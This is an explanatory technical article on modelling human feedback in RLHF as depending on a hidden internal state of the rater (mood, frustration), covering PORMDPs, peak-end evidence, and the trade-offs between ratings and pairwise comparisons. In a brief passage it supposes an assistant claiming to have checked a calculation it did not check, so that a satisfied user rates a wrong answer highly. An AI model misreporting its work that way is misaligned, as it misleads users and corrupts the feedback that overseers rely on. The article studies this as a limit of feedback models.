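# Modelling human feedback as a hidden state in sequential decisions: ratings and pairwise comparisons

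## What is a hidden feedback state, and why might one be needed?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, which is a numerical score. For many tasks, such as writing helpful explanations, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge samples of the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns from their judgements. A hidden feedback state is a condition of the person, such as mood, confidence or expectation, that changes while they watch or read, affects their judgement, and never appears in the agent's data. Most RLHF methods leave out such a state, but a smaller body of work models it.

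### Decision processes, policies and regret

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). An episode has H steps. At step h, the agent observes a situation s_h and takes an action a_h. The probabilities of the next situation depend only on s_h and a_h, which is called the Markov property. The reward r(s_h, a_h) in an ordinary MDP is also Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current situation and action. A non-Markovian reward also depends on what came before. The sequence of situations and actions so far is the history, and a complete history is a trajectory, written τ.

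A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. Its value V is the average total reward it earns in an episode. Regret measures the reward lost while learning. It is the sum, over T episodes, of the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the agent ran in each episode.

Regret(T) = Σ_t [V(best policy) − V(policy in episode t)]

If the best policy is worth 10 points an episode and the agent's first three policies are worth 4, 7 and 9, the regret after three episodes is 6 + 3 + 1 = 10. When people compare two trajectories, the agent runs two policies in each round, and dueling regret counts their average shortfall. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) explains that both policies count because a user who sees two options should be satisfied with either.

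The agent often cannot see everything that matters. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the state evolves as in an MDP, but the agent receives only observations that carry some information about it. The agent can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden state given everything observed so far. Suppose an agent thinks a reader is equally likely to be frustrated or content. Frustrated readers scroll back 80% of the time, and content ones 20%. If the reader scrolls back, the agent's belief that the reader is frustrated rises from 0.5 to 0.8 by Bayes' rule.

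### The standard account of a human judgement

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as the dominant way of aligning language models with human values. In the standard procedure, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. Raters then compare pairs of outputs, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. Finally, the developers train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty that keeps it close to the model from the first stage.

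The middle stage needs a theory of how a person arrives at a judgement. The usual one, as Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, describe it, is that the person scores each step independently and adds up the scores. The total is the return, G:

G(τ) = r(s_1, a_1) + r(s_2, a_2) + … + r(s_H, a_H)

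For comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two returns into a probability:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The link function σ is the logistic curve here. Two trajectories with equal returns each win half the time. A trajectory with a return one point higher than the other's wins about 73% of the time, and one with a return three points higher wins about 95% of the time. Training the reward model means finding the r that makes the recorded choices most probable.

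The two formulas are separate assumptions, and the doubts below mostly concern the sum. For example, suppose a user asks an assistant for help with a calculation and compares two four-step answers. A clear step is worth +1 and a confusing one −1. Answer A has its confusing step at the start, answer B has it at the end, and the other steps are clear. Both returns are 2, so the standard account predicts that the user is equally likely to prefer either answer.

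Now suppose that a confusing step frustrates the user, and that a frustrated user gives later clear steps only half credit. Answer A drops to −1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, answer B stays at 2, and the user prefers B about 82% of the time. A different user might judge an answer by averaging its worst step and its last. For that user, A is worth 0 and B is worth −1, so they prefer A about 73% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show that two plausible users can have opposite preferences over the same steps, so "order matters" is too vague a basis for a model. Each user carries forward an internal state, written u, while reading. For the first user it is frustration, and for the second it is the memory of the worst step.

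The example is a coarser version of one from Kausik and colleagues. In theirs, the action is a single token (a word or part of a word) and the situation is the text so far. The internal state may be an emotion, such as happiness, frustration or amusement, or a number between 0 and 1 representing the reader's confidence that the text is heading towards a coherent response.

The additive formula still works if the whole history counts as the current situation, because a step's reward can then depend on everything before it. This is called history-summarisation, and its drawback is that the number of situations grows exponentially with the length of the answer. With ten possible steps at each of four positions, there are 10,000 complete answers. With twenty positions there are 10²⁰, and an agent that treats each as a separate situation will almost never see the same one twice. Reward models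 for language models do something similar in practice, since they take the prompt and the full answer as input and give one score. A large network can generalise across similar texts, so it may well pick up the effect of an early confusing step. But it gives the same text the same score every time, so it cannot represent a difference between a fresh rater's reading and a tired rater's reading of that text.

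A person's feedback can depend on the past without being mistaken. Early and colleagues mention cognitive biases and limited memory as causes, but also preferences about the order in which things happen. For example, a reader may reasonably want a term defined before it is used, which makes their reward non-Markovian.

### Evidence from neuroscience and psychology

Kausik and colleagues take their main empirical motivation from a neuroscience review, *The emergence and influence of internal states* (Flavell, Gogolla and colleagues, 2022). The review describes fear, hunger, arousal and similar states as "partially hidden variables that profoundly shape perception, cognition, and action". Researchers infer them from behaviour, physiology or neural activity. Such states tend to affect many responses at once, grow with the strength of the stimulus, carry over to similar stimuli and feel good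 or bad. They also persist. For example, a rat that has learned to associate a tone with a shock stays frozen well after the tone stops.

Persistence is the property that conflicts with treating step rewards as independent, because when a state persists, a response can depend on a stimulus that is already gone. In their review, Flavell and colleagues concentrate on animals in which experiments are feasible, mostly worms, flies, fish and rodents, rather than on people rating chatbots, though they expect the general principles to have some relevance for humans. They also leave open how to distinguish states such as fear and anxiety, and whether behaviour always reveals the state. The review therefore makes it reasonable to include a variable u in a model of feedback, but gives little guidance on what u should contain.

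Psychology offers more direct evidence about verdicts. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students complete two trials. In the short trial, they held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. Those extra seconds were still unpleasant, but less so. The average reading on a moment-by-moment discomfort meter, which ran from 0 to 14, fell by 2.65 points from about 8.3. The experimenters varied which trial came first and which hand was used. Asked to choose one trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 students chose the long one. In a replication without the meter, 24 of 37 did.

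If every painful second carries a negative reward, the extra 30 seconds lower the sum, so the additive account with Bradley–Terry noise predicts that fewer than half would choose the long trial. The account could still hold if the warming felt good in itself, so that the last 30 seconds earned a positive reward. Kahneman and colleagues doubted this because they did not think the same students would have kept their hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, but they did not test this.

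Their explanation is the peak-end rule, which says that people judge a past episode largely by its most intense moment and its last one, and give little weight to its length. The rule also fits the differences between students. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by two points or more at the end, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. A decision model can represent the rule with a small internal state that holds only the worst moment so far and the latest one. An earlier experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe is closer to rating, because the judges evaluated someone else's experience from a series of discomfort scores. They considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort.

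Later work partly supports the peak-end rule. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 between peak-end scores and overall verdicts, and essentially no effect of duration. But the plain average of all moments predicted verdicts about equally well. Among trajectories of the same length, the average and the sum give the same ranking, so the additive formula may be a fair approximation for answers of equal length but a poor one when lengths differ. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reviews the limits of the rule and cites a study of ordinary days in three national samples, in which the duration-weighted average predicted verdicts best and people largely ignored endings. Reading an AI system's answer is probably more like an ordinary day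 than like exposure to ice water.

### How close is this to raters of AI output?

A few studies come closer. Xie and Li (2026), in *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, had 32 students learn four or eight words in a vocabulary app. The students' overall feeling afterwards correlated at 0.76 with the average of the peak and the end, compared with 0.31 for the average over all pages. The sample is small, and the page ratings came from a replay of the screen recording, so they also rely on memory. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that a successful suggestion in the final turn affects the overall impression more than the turns before it. A fixed set of weights that favours late turns would explain this without any changing state in the user.

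The evidence is even weaker for the raters who supply RLHF data. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets of human ratings and found that annotators' inconsistency systematically pushed results in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. A shifting internal state could produce such inconsistency, but so could having no real opinion, the possibility that most interests Ghafouri and colleagues. They also expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better than another.

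In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that stressful working conditions can shift what raters prefer, and they present a plan for testing this. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with much less from ranking answers. Released datasets usually lack any measure of the rater's state, workload or breaks. None of these studies tracked raters' moods as they read an AI-generated answer and tested whether mood changed the verdict. The hidden state is a well-motivated modelling assumption for RLHF, but the size of its effect in practice is unknown.

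### Hidden from whom?

In the running example, the agent sees every word of the conversation but not the user's frustration. Kausik and colleagues model this case, in which the agent fully observes situations and actions, and only the reward depends on something unseen. Their model differs from a POMDP, which requires the next hidden state to depend only on the current state and action, whereas a user's frustration at step four may depend on the entire answer up to that point.

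The person may also see part of the environment that is hidden from the agent. For example, a user's spreadsheet might have a locked column that makes step three impossible and that the assistant cannot detect. Early and colleagues use the same equations for this case as for a psychological state, and a low rating alone does not distinguish the two. But a locked column calls for another method, while frustration may call for a shorter explanation.

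Part of the environment may also be hidden from the person. For example, an assistant may report that it has checked a calculation when the user cannot see whether it did. A contented user may then rate a wrong answer highly, and even a perfect estimate of that user's mood would not reveal the mistake.

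## How does the decision model represent a person's internal state?

Kausik and colleagues represent the person with a partially observed reward-state Markov decision process, or PORMDP. It is an ordinary MDP with one extra variable, the internal state u, which affects the reward and is never observed by the agent. They call reinforcement learning in such a process PORRL.

### The parts of the model

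In the running example, a user reads a four-step calculation one step at a time. The situation s_h is the point the calculation has reached, and the action a_h is to write either a clear step or a confusing one. The user's mood does not affect the next situation.

The internal state u_h belongs to a set U. For this user, U has two elements, content and frustrated.

A generator, w_h, takes all the earlier situations, actions and internal states, together with the current situation and action, and produces a probability distribution over U. The internal state u_h is drawn at random from that distribution. Suppose a user starts content and stays content while the steps are clear. A confusing step leaves them frustrated at the next step with probability 0.8, and each clear step calms a frustrated user with probability 0.5. The distribution here depends on only one earlier step, but the definition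 allows any dependence on the past. For example, another user might lose patience only at the third confusing step, however far apart the three are.

The reward r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h) is the user's satisfaction at step h. As before, a clear step is worth 1, or 0.5 if the user is frustrated, and a confusing step is worth −1.

Rewards and feedback arise only at certain steps, and p is the number of these feedback steps. If the user clicks thumbs up or down after every step, p is 4. If they give one rating at the end, p is 1, and the earlier steps affect the reward and feedback only through what u_4 retains. To reproduce the running example's totals from one final rating, the internal state must hold the credit so far as well as the mood. The model therefore needs a richer internal state for the same person when they give feedback less often.

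The feedback o_h is a random response to the reward. Its average is σ_h(r_h), where σ_h is the link function. Its noise must be subgaussian, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution. If users give a thumbs up or down and the link is logistic, a content user approves of a clear step 73% of the time and a frustrated user 62% of the time. Either kind of user approves of a confusing step 27% of the time. For comparisons, two trajectories run side by side, and the feedback depends on the difference between their rewards.

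In this definition, mood can affect the feedback only through the reward. Some frustrated users may benefit from a clear step as much as anyone and still click thumbs down out of irritation. The model does not represent that irritation separately from the reward, so it treats the irritation as a real loss of value, which an agent that maximises value will try to avoid.

### Averaging over moods that nobody observes

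The agent's policy chooses a_h from the situations and actions so far. It has no access to u, and it does not react to feedback from earlier in the same episode, although the agent can use that feedback to choose a better policy for the next episode. The value of a policy π is now also an average over internal states:

V_w(π) = average of Σ r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h) over situations, actions and internal states

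The sum runs over the feedback steps. Computing this average requires the generator, and no amount of data can reveal the generator, because u never appears in the data. Kausik and colleagues therefore replace w_h with g_h(τ[h]), the distribution of u_h given only the observed history τ[h] = (s_1, a_1, …, s_h, a_h). This gives a second formula for the value:

V_g(π) = average, over observed trajectories, of Σ (average of r_h(s_h, u, a_h) with u drawn from g_h(τ[h]))

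They prove a lemma that V_w(π) = V_g(π) for every policy of this kind. The running example shows why. Answer A has its confusing step first and three clear steps after it. With the generator above, the user's mood can take four courses:

| Mood at steps 2, 3 and 4 | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| content, content, content | 0.2 | 2 |
| frustrated, content, content | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| frustrated, frustrated, content | 0.2 | 1 |
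| frustrated, frustrated, frustrated | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The average total is 1.3. The second formula uses only the chance of frustration at each step (0.8, then 0.4, then 0.2), not the four courses. The average rewards are −1, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, which also add up to 1.3.

The two results agree because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, which lets us treat each step separately. The reward at each step involves only the current mood, so it makes no difference how that mood is connected to earlier moods. The lemma covers only averages. The chances 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 do not determine how often a user's total is as low as 0.5, so a designer who wants to avoid very bad sessions cannot rely on the lemma.

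The restriction on policies is also necessary. If the assistant added a recap whenever the user clicked thumbs down, histories with a recap would come mostly from frustrated users. The distribution of u given the history would then depend on the policy, so no single g_h could represent it for every policy.

The lemma makes learning possible because it removes everything unobservable from the objective. If f_h(τ[h]) is the average reward at step h given the observed history, the value of a policy depends only on the transition probabilities and f. The feedback is a noisy measurement of f, so the agent does not have to find out what u is. For instance, swapping the labels "content" and "frustrated" throughout the model leaves f unchanged.

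### Three familiar models as special cases

If U has a single element, the internal state carries no information, and the PORMDP is an ordinary MDP.

A second kind of model scores the whole trajectory. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study an agent that receives a single yes or no at the end of each episode. The agent can compute a list of numbers φ(τ), called features, that describes the trajectory. The probability of a yes is σ(θ·φ(τ)), where σ is the logistic curve and θ contains one unknown weight per feature. For the user who averages the worst step and the last, the features are the scores of those two steps, and both weights are 0.5. Kausik and colleagues obtain this model by taking θ·φ(τ) as the internal state, with feedback only at step H. If the features record which action the agent took in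 which situation at each step, θ·φ(τ) is a sum of step rewards. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that observes such a sum for the whole trajectory.

Chatterji and colleagues define value as the probability of a yes, whereas a PORMDP adds up rewards before the link function. The two objectives can favour different behaviour even when the score is a plain sum. Suppose that before the last step, the agent can either leave the score as it is or take a gamble that adds or subtracts 2 points with equal probability. Both options give the same average score. At a score of −3, the gamble raises the chance of a yes from 5% to 14%, while at +3 it lowers the chance from 95% to 86%. An agent that maximises the chance of a yes should gamble only when its score is negative, so it has to remember its score. A PORMDP can represent this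 objective only if the reward itself is the probability of a yes, with no further link function.

The third case is the reward machine, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses to define rewards that depend on the past. A reward machine has a finite set of states and starts in one of them. A labelling function turns each step in the environment into a set of events, such as "reached the coffee". The current machine state and these events determine the next machine state, and each machine state has its own reward function. In the paper's example, a robot earns 1 for delivering coffee to an office without breaking any decorations on the way. Reaching the office earns nothing in the starting state and 1 in the state that follows "reached the coffee". The reward is non-Markovian given only the robot's location, but Markovian given both the location and the machine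 state.

The simplest user in the running example always gets frustrated at a confusing step and never calms down. A reward machine with two states, content and frustrated, represents this user. The event "confusing step" moves the machine from content to frustrated.

Toro Icarte and colleagues give their agent the reward machine, so it can base its actions on the machine's state. An agent in a PORMDP sees neither the machine nor its state. Classical reward machines produce fixed numbers, so they cannot express random rewards, a limitation that motivates *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025). In a PORMDP, the feedback distribution supplies the randomness. A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot count without limit. This matters little in an episode of fixed length H, where H + 1 states are enough to count how often something has happened. A PORMDP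 can represent any dependence on the past by letting U contain every possible history, but then the internal state is no simpler than the history it was supposed to summarise.

### How the model relates to a POMDP

A POMDP requires a Markovian hidden state. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) also assumes that the reward is a known function of the observation.

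Kausik and colleagues point out that treating the pair (s, u) as the hidden state does not turn a PORMDP into a POMDP, because the pair need not be Markovian. For example, two users may have reached the same point in an answer and both still be content, though one has met two confusing steps and the other none. If users lose patience at the third confusing step, another confusing step will frustrate only the first user, even though s, u and the action a are the same for both.

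We can fix this by adding the number of confusing steps, or in the worst case the entire past, to the hidden state. Every PORMDP then formally becomes a POMDP, so the claim that PORMDPs are not a special case of POMDPs holds for the hidden state (s, u) but not for every possible hidden state. However, the number of hidden states can then grow exponentially with the length of the episode. The rewards also still depend on something hidden, whereas the guarantees of Liu and colleagues require rewards that the agent can compute from what it observes.

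A PORMDP is not more general than a POMDP either, because its observed situations must be Markovian. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot with a camera. One image may show where the robot is but not how fast it is moving, so the next image depends on more than the current image and action. A PORMDP with images as situations therefore cannot describe this robot.

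Conversation raises the same difficulty. A frustrated user may write shorter replies or leave. Those replies are part of the next situation, so that situation depends on the user's mood. The PORMDP excludes this unless the description of the situation already contains enough of the past to determine the mood, so it is better suited to a person who reads and rates than to one who replies. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, instead treat the user's beliefs, goals and feelings as part of a hidden environment, and text and clicks as noisy observations of it. Their agent has to maintain a belief about the hidden state before it can learn a reward.

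The distinction affects how hard learning is. Liu and colleagues review results showing that, in the worst case, learning a POMDP takes a number of samples exponential in the episode length. Even when the agent knows the whole model, computing the best policy is PSPACE-complete, so experts do not expect a fast general method to exist. In a PORMDP, the agent observes everything that influences the next situation, so it can estimate the transition probabilities by counting. The reward function f remains difficult to learn because it may depend on the whole history.

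### The assumption of a deterministic decoder

For their algorithms, Kausik and colleagues add an assumption about g. They take it to be a deterministic function, so that the observed history fixes the internal state exactly. Such a function is a decoder. The agent does not know the decoder, but it does know a class of candidate functions that contains it. The average reward given the history then becomes

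f_h(τ[h]) = r_h(s_h, g_h(τ[h−1]), a_h)

The decoder here uses the history only up to the previous step. This makes little difference, because the reward already takes the current situation and action as inputs.

Efroni and colleagues make a similar assumption for POMDPs, but their decoder uses only the last m steps. For example, two images are enough to work out a robot's velocity. They prove that the number of episodes needed can grow as A^m, where A is the number of actions, so in general a longer memory requires many more episodes. A decoder for a person may need the whole episode, since a reader annoyed by the first line may still be annoyed at the end.

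Under this assumption, two people who have read the same text are in the same state, and their ratings differ only because the feedback is random. The assumption fails for the user who has a 0.8 probability of becoming frustrated at a confusing step. It also excludes lasting differences between people and moods with causes outside the conversation, such as a bad night's sleep.

One remedy is to record the outside causes and include them in the situation. For example, the first situation could include who is rating and how long they have been working. The definition allows this, but recording them requires data that developers rarely release.

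A second remedy is to average over the unknown moods. In the published version of their paper, Kausik and colleagues assume a deterministic decoder for simplicity, but say their theory also holds for a random one as long as the reward given the history is subgaussian. However, averaging is only straightforward when the link function is linear. Suppose an ambitious explanation is worth 4 to a rested user and −1 to a tired one, and users are equally likely to be either. A plain explanation is worth 1 to everyone. The ambitious explanation has the higher average reward, 1.5 against 1. Yet with a logistic link, users approve of it only 63% of the time, compared with 73% for the plain one. An agent that converts these approval rates back into rewards will estimate 0.5 for the ambitious explanation and 1 for the plain one, and so rank them in the wrong order.

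Averaging also prevents the policy from adapting to feedback within an episode. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) studies a process in which one of several reward functions is chosen at random at the start of each episode and the agent is not told which. This is a reasonable model of a mood that someone brings to the conversation. For example, half of all users might want short answers and half long ones, with each of four answers earning 1 if its length suits the user and 0 otherwise. A policy that ignores feedback within the episode, as policies in a PORMDP do, earns 2 on average. The first reward reveals which length the user wants, so a policy that uses it can earn 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 on average. Ignoring feedback can therefore greatly reduce the reward when the mood comes from outside the conversation, but it makes no difference when the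 decoder is deterministic and the agent knows the model, because the history already determines the state.

Kwon and colleagues also show how to detect such a mood from correlations between rewards in the same episode. In the example, short and long answers each succeed half the time, so the average rewards don't show that there are two kinds of user. But two short answers in the same episode always succeed or fail together, so both succeed with probability 0.5, rather than the 0.25 expected if the outcomes were independent. For two equally likely reward functions, they use these correlations to learn a near-optimal policy, and the number of episodes they need grows with the square of the number of situation-action pairs.

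The same idea can be used to test the deterministic decoder. If the text fully determines the reader's state and the noise in each rating is independent, then among people who read the same text, a harsh rating halfway through does not predict a harsh rating at the end. If it does, the readers were in different states. Collecting ratings from the same people on several days would then help separate passing moods from permanent strictness.

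### Why the agent needs memory

Even with a deterministic decoder, an agent that looks only at the current situation can fail no matter how much data it has. Kausik and colleagues prove this with an example that we can read as a short conversation.

Each message from the user is either ordinary (s1) or a request to be brief (s2). The conversation has three steps and starts with an ordinary message. At steps 2 and 3 the two kinds of message are equally likely, whatever the assistant does. The assistant can answer briefly (a1) or in full (a2). At the end the reward is 1 if the assistant answered in full until the first request for brevity and briefly from then on, and 0 otherwise. There are four possible conversations, each with probability 1/4:

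| Messages | Answers that earn the reward |
|---|---|
| s1, s1, s1 | a2, a2, a2 |
| s1, s1, s2 | a2, a2, a1 |
| s1, s2, s1 | a2, a1, a1 |
| s1, s2, s2 | a2, a1, a1 |

An assistant with memory can answer correctly in all four, so its value is 1. It only has to remember whether the user has already asked for brevity.

A memoryless assistant may take into account the current message and the number of the step, but nothing else. Its problem is an ordinary message at step 3. In the first conversation it should answer in full, and in the third it should answer briefly, but the two cases look the same to it. Let q be the probability that it answers in full there. Even if it does everything else correctly, its value is

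q/4 + 1/4 + (1 − q)/4 + 1/4 = 3/4

The four terms follow the order of the table. The q's cancel, so both choices at step 3 are equally good and randomising does not help. A memoryless assistant therefore loses at least 1/4 per conversation on average, a regret of at least 250 after 1,000 conversations. Kausik and colleagues get the same bound of 3/4, but their printed calculation, unlike this one, does not let the memoryless policy respond to the current message.

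The agent's memory can be much smaller than the full history. In this example it is a single yes or no. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method in which the agent updates a compact summary of the past at every step, and training adjusts the summary and the policy together to increase the reward. The agent's summary may not resemble the person's own state.

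Whether a real system faces this problem depends on what counts as the situation. If the situation is all of the text so far, as in the language-model example of Kausik and colleagues, a policy that reads it cannot miss an earlier request. But this is history-summarisation, which has exponentially many situations. The internal state is still useful here because, if many different texts leave a reader equally frustrated, an agent that has learned which texts these are can use a rating of one to predict the ratings of the others.

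## What do ratings and comparisons each reveal about the hidden reward?

In the model of Kausik and colleagues, the link function σ acts on the reward itself in a rating and on a difference of rewards in a comparison:

| | Rating | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The person judges | one trajectory, with reward r | two trajectories, with rewards r₁ and r₂ |
| Average feedback | σ(r) | σ(r₁ − r₂) |
| What the average reveals | r | r₁ − r₂ |

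The last row assumes that the developer knows σ and that σ is strictly increasing. With a logistic link, an approval rate of 88% means a reward of 2. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an additive constant. If people choose one answer over another 88% of the time, the preferred answer's reward is 2 higher, but the two rewards could be 2 and 0 or 102 and 100.

Comparisons between conversations of equal length cannot reveal a constant c added to every reward, but this often doesn't matter. If every conversation has p feedback steps, the constant raises the value of every policy by pc, so the best policy and the regret stay the same. The constant does matter if the assistant can end a conversation early. The assistant should continue if each further step is worth 1 and stop if each is worth −1, and these comparisons cannot distinguish the two cases. A developer also can't use them to determine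 whether an assistant is good enough to release.

The zero point of a rating is also less fixed than the table suggests. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item, whose score is the threshold between a favourable and an unfavourable judgement, and estimate this threshold from the data. On this view, an approval rate of 88% means the answer scores 2 above the rater's threshold, which may be higher for a strict rater than for a lenient one.

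### Moods that cancel

Suppose an answer is worth 1, and a user's mood adds 1 on a good day and subtracts 1 on a bad day. The reward is then 2 on a good day and 0 on a bad day, so the probability of approval drops from 0.88 to 0.50. A developer who sees only the ratings may conclude that the answers have become worse.

Now suppose the user compares this answer with one worth 0, in the same sitting. The rewards are 2 and 1 on a good day and 0 and −1 on a bad day. The difference is 1 either way, so the user picks the better answer 73% of the time whatever their mood.

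The mood cancels out of a comparison because it adds the same amount to both rewards. If the user reads the two answers on different days and the moods on those days are independent, they prefer the better answer only 67% of the time. A mood that multiplies rewards doesn't fully cancel either. In the running example, frustration halves the credit for a clear step. This shrinks the reward gap between a clear step and a confusing one from 2 to 1.5, so a frustrated user prefers the clear step 82% of the time, compared with 88% for a content user.

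Comparisons can cancel out a mood that the user brings to both answers while keeping the effect of a mood that one answer causes. If the first answer frustrates the user and the second doesn't, only the first loses reward, and the agent needs to learn this. But because a shared mood cancels out, a developer can't use comparisons to find out whether users are having a bad day.

### Saturation

The slope of the link function is how fast the average feedback changes as the input changes. For the logistic curve, the slope at x is σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). This is 0.045 at a reward of 3, where nearly everyone already approves, and 0.235 at a reward difference of 0.5.

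If two good answers have hidden rewards of 3 and 3.5, their approval rates are 95.3% and 97.1%, which are hard to tell apart. In a direct comparison, the better answer wins 62% of the time, which is easier to distinguish from the 50% expected if the answers were equally good.

With many yes/no responses, the variance of an estimated reward, or of an estimated difference, is about 1/(n × slope), where n is the number of responses. For n comparisons, the variance of the estimated gap is 1/(0.235n), or about 4.3/n. For n ratings, half for each answer, the two variances add up to about 115/n. One comparison is therefore worth about 27 ratings here, or about 13 per answer read, since each comparison requires reading two answers.

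Comparisons also saturate when the two options are far apart. For answers worth 3 and −3, the difference is 6, where the slope is only 0.0025. The variance is about 405/n from comparisons and 89/n from ratings, so ratings are more than four times as informative in this case. Comparisons are most useful between similar options, and ratings for options near the rater's threshold.

Kausik and colleagues limit saturation by assuming that rewards stay within a bound B and that the inverse of the link function magnifies errors by at most a fixed factor. With a logistic link and B = 3, this factor is about 22 for ratings and about 405 for comparisons, because the difference between two rewards can reach 6.

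A scale with more points helps only if people use all of it. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked people to rate a small language model's answers from 1 to 7. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, and a large share scored 7.

### When the internal state is random

Ratings can put answers in the wrong order when moods vary at random, as in the example of the ambitious explanation. Comparisons of such answers can go wrong in a different way. Suppose an answer is worth 0 to half its readers and 4 to the other half. The average approval is (0.50 + 0.98)/2 = 0.74. Inverting this gives a reward of 1.05, but the true mean is 2.

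A rival answer is worth 1.5 to every reader. Readers approve of it 82% of the time, so ratings rank it above the variable answer, even though the variable answer has the higher true mean. In a comparison, the variable answer wins 18% of the time with the first group of readers and 92% with the second, or 55% overall. Comparisons therefore rank the two answers correctly, but the implied gap is 0.2 and the true gap is 0.5.

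This is partly luck, because an answer worth 10 to a fifth of readers and 0 to the rest also has a mean of 2 but wins only 42% of comparisons with an answer worth 1. Comparisons give little weight to how much the enthusiastic minority gains.

Comparing the variable answer with several steady ones shows that something is varying:

| Reward of the steady rival | Wins for an answer worth 2 to everyone | Wins for an answer worth 0 or 4 |
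|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 74% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 12% | 26% |

The win rates in the last column change more slowly. Inattention has much the same effect. If half the readers choose at random, the answer worth 2 to everyone wins 69%, 50% and 31% of the time. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, argues that comparisons alone cannot in general separate reward from attention and default tendencies. A result near 50% may mean that two answers are equally good or that readers missed the difference.

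### What the comparison model leaves out

In the comparison model, each trajectory has its own internal state, so the reward of the second trajectory depends only on its own history. The model therefore omits any effect that seeing the first might have on the person's judgement of the second.

Frustration carried over from one answer to the next can strongly bias a comparison. The simplest user in the running example gets frustrated at a confusing step and never calms down. Answer B has three clear steps and then a confusing one, so it is worth 2. Answer C is clear throughout and worth 4, so the model predicts that the user prefers C 88% of the time. But a user who reads B first is still frustrated when C begins. Each step of C then earns half credit, so C is also worth 2 and the user is equally likely to choose either answer. If half of users read C first, C wins 69% of the time overall,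 so randomising the order does not remove the bias.

Real data may contain an order effect. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate two responses to the same prompt and then choose between them. The annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the later response may have made a stronger impression, or that better models may have written more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness ratings also favoured the second response, 39.3% to 33.9%. That is consistent with a real difference in quality, but reading the first response could also have influenced the rating of the second.

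Under this model, preferences also cannot be circular. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, and found more circularity than sampling noise would explain. Assigning each language model a single reward cannot reproduce those votes. But the votes come from many users and prompts, and pooling them can create circles even when each user is consistent.

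People may also compare something other than total reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving game in which each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. A short stretch of driving that collects coins can have a higher total than one that heads straight for the goal but hasn't reached it yet, even though the second shows better decisions. When people were trained to judge by either total reward or the quality of the decisions, their choices closely followed that criterion. The training for one of the criteria had no effect in a new setting. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some cases but not others. The reward that a developer infers from comparisons therefore depends partly on the instructions.

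### Experiments with both kinds of feedback

If people compared two items by silently scoring each and subtracting, then asking for scores would give at least as much information as asking for a choice. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each task went to 100 workers. At random, a worker got either a version that asked for numbers or one that asked which of two items had the larger number. Shah and colleagues then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. Five tasks had known answers:

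| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

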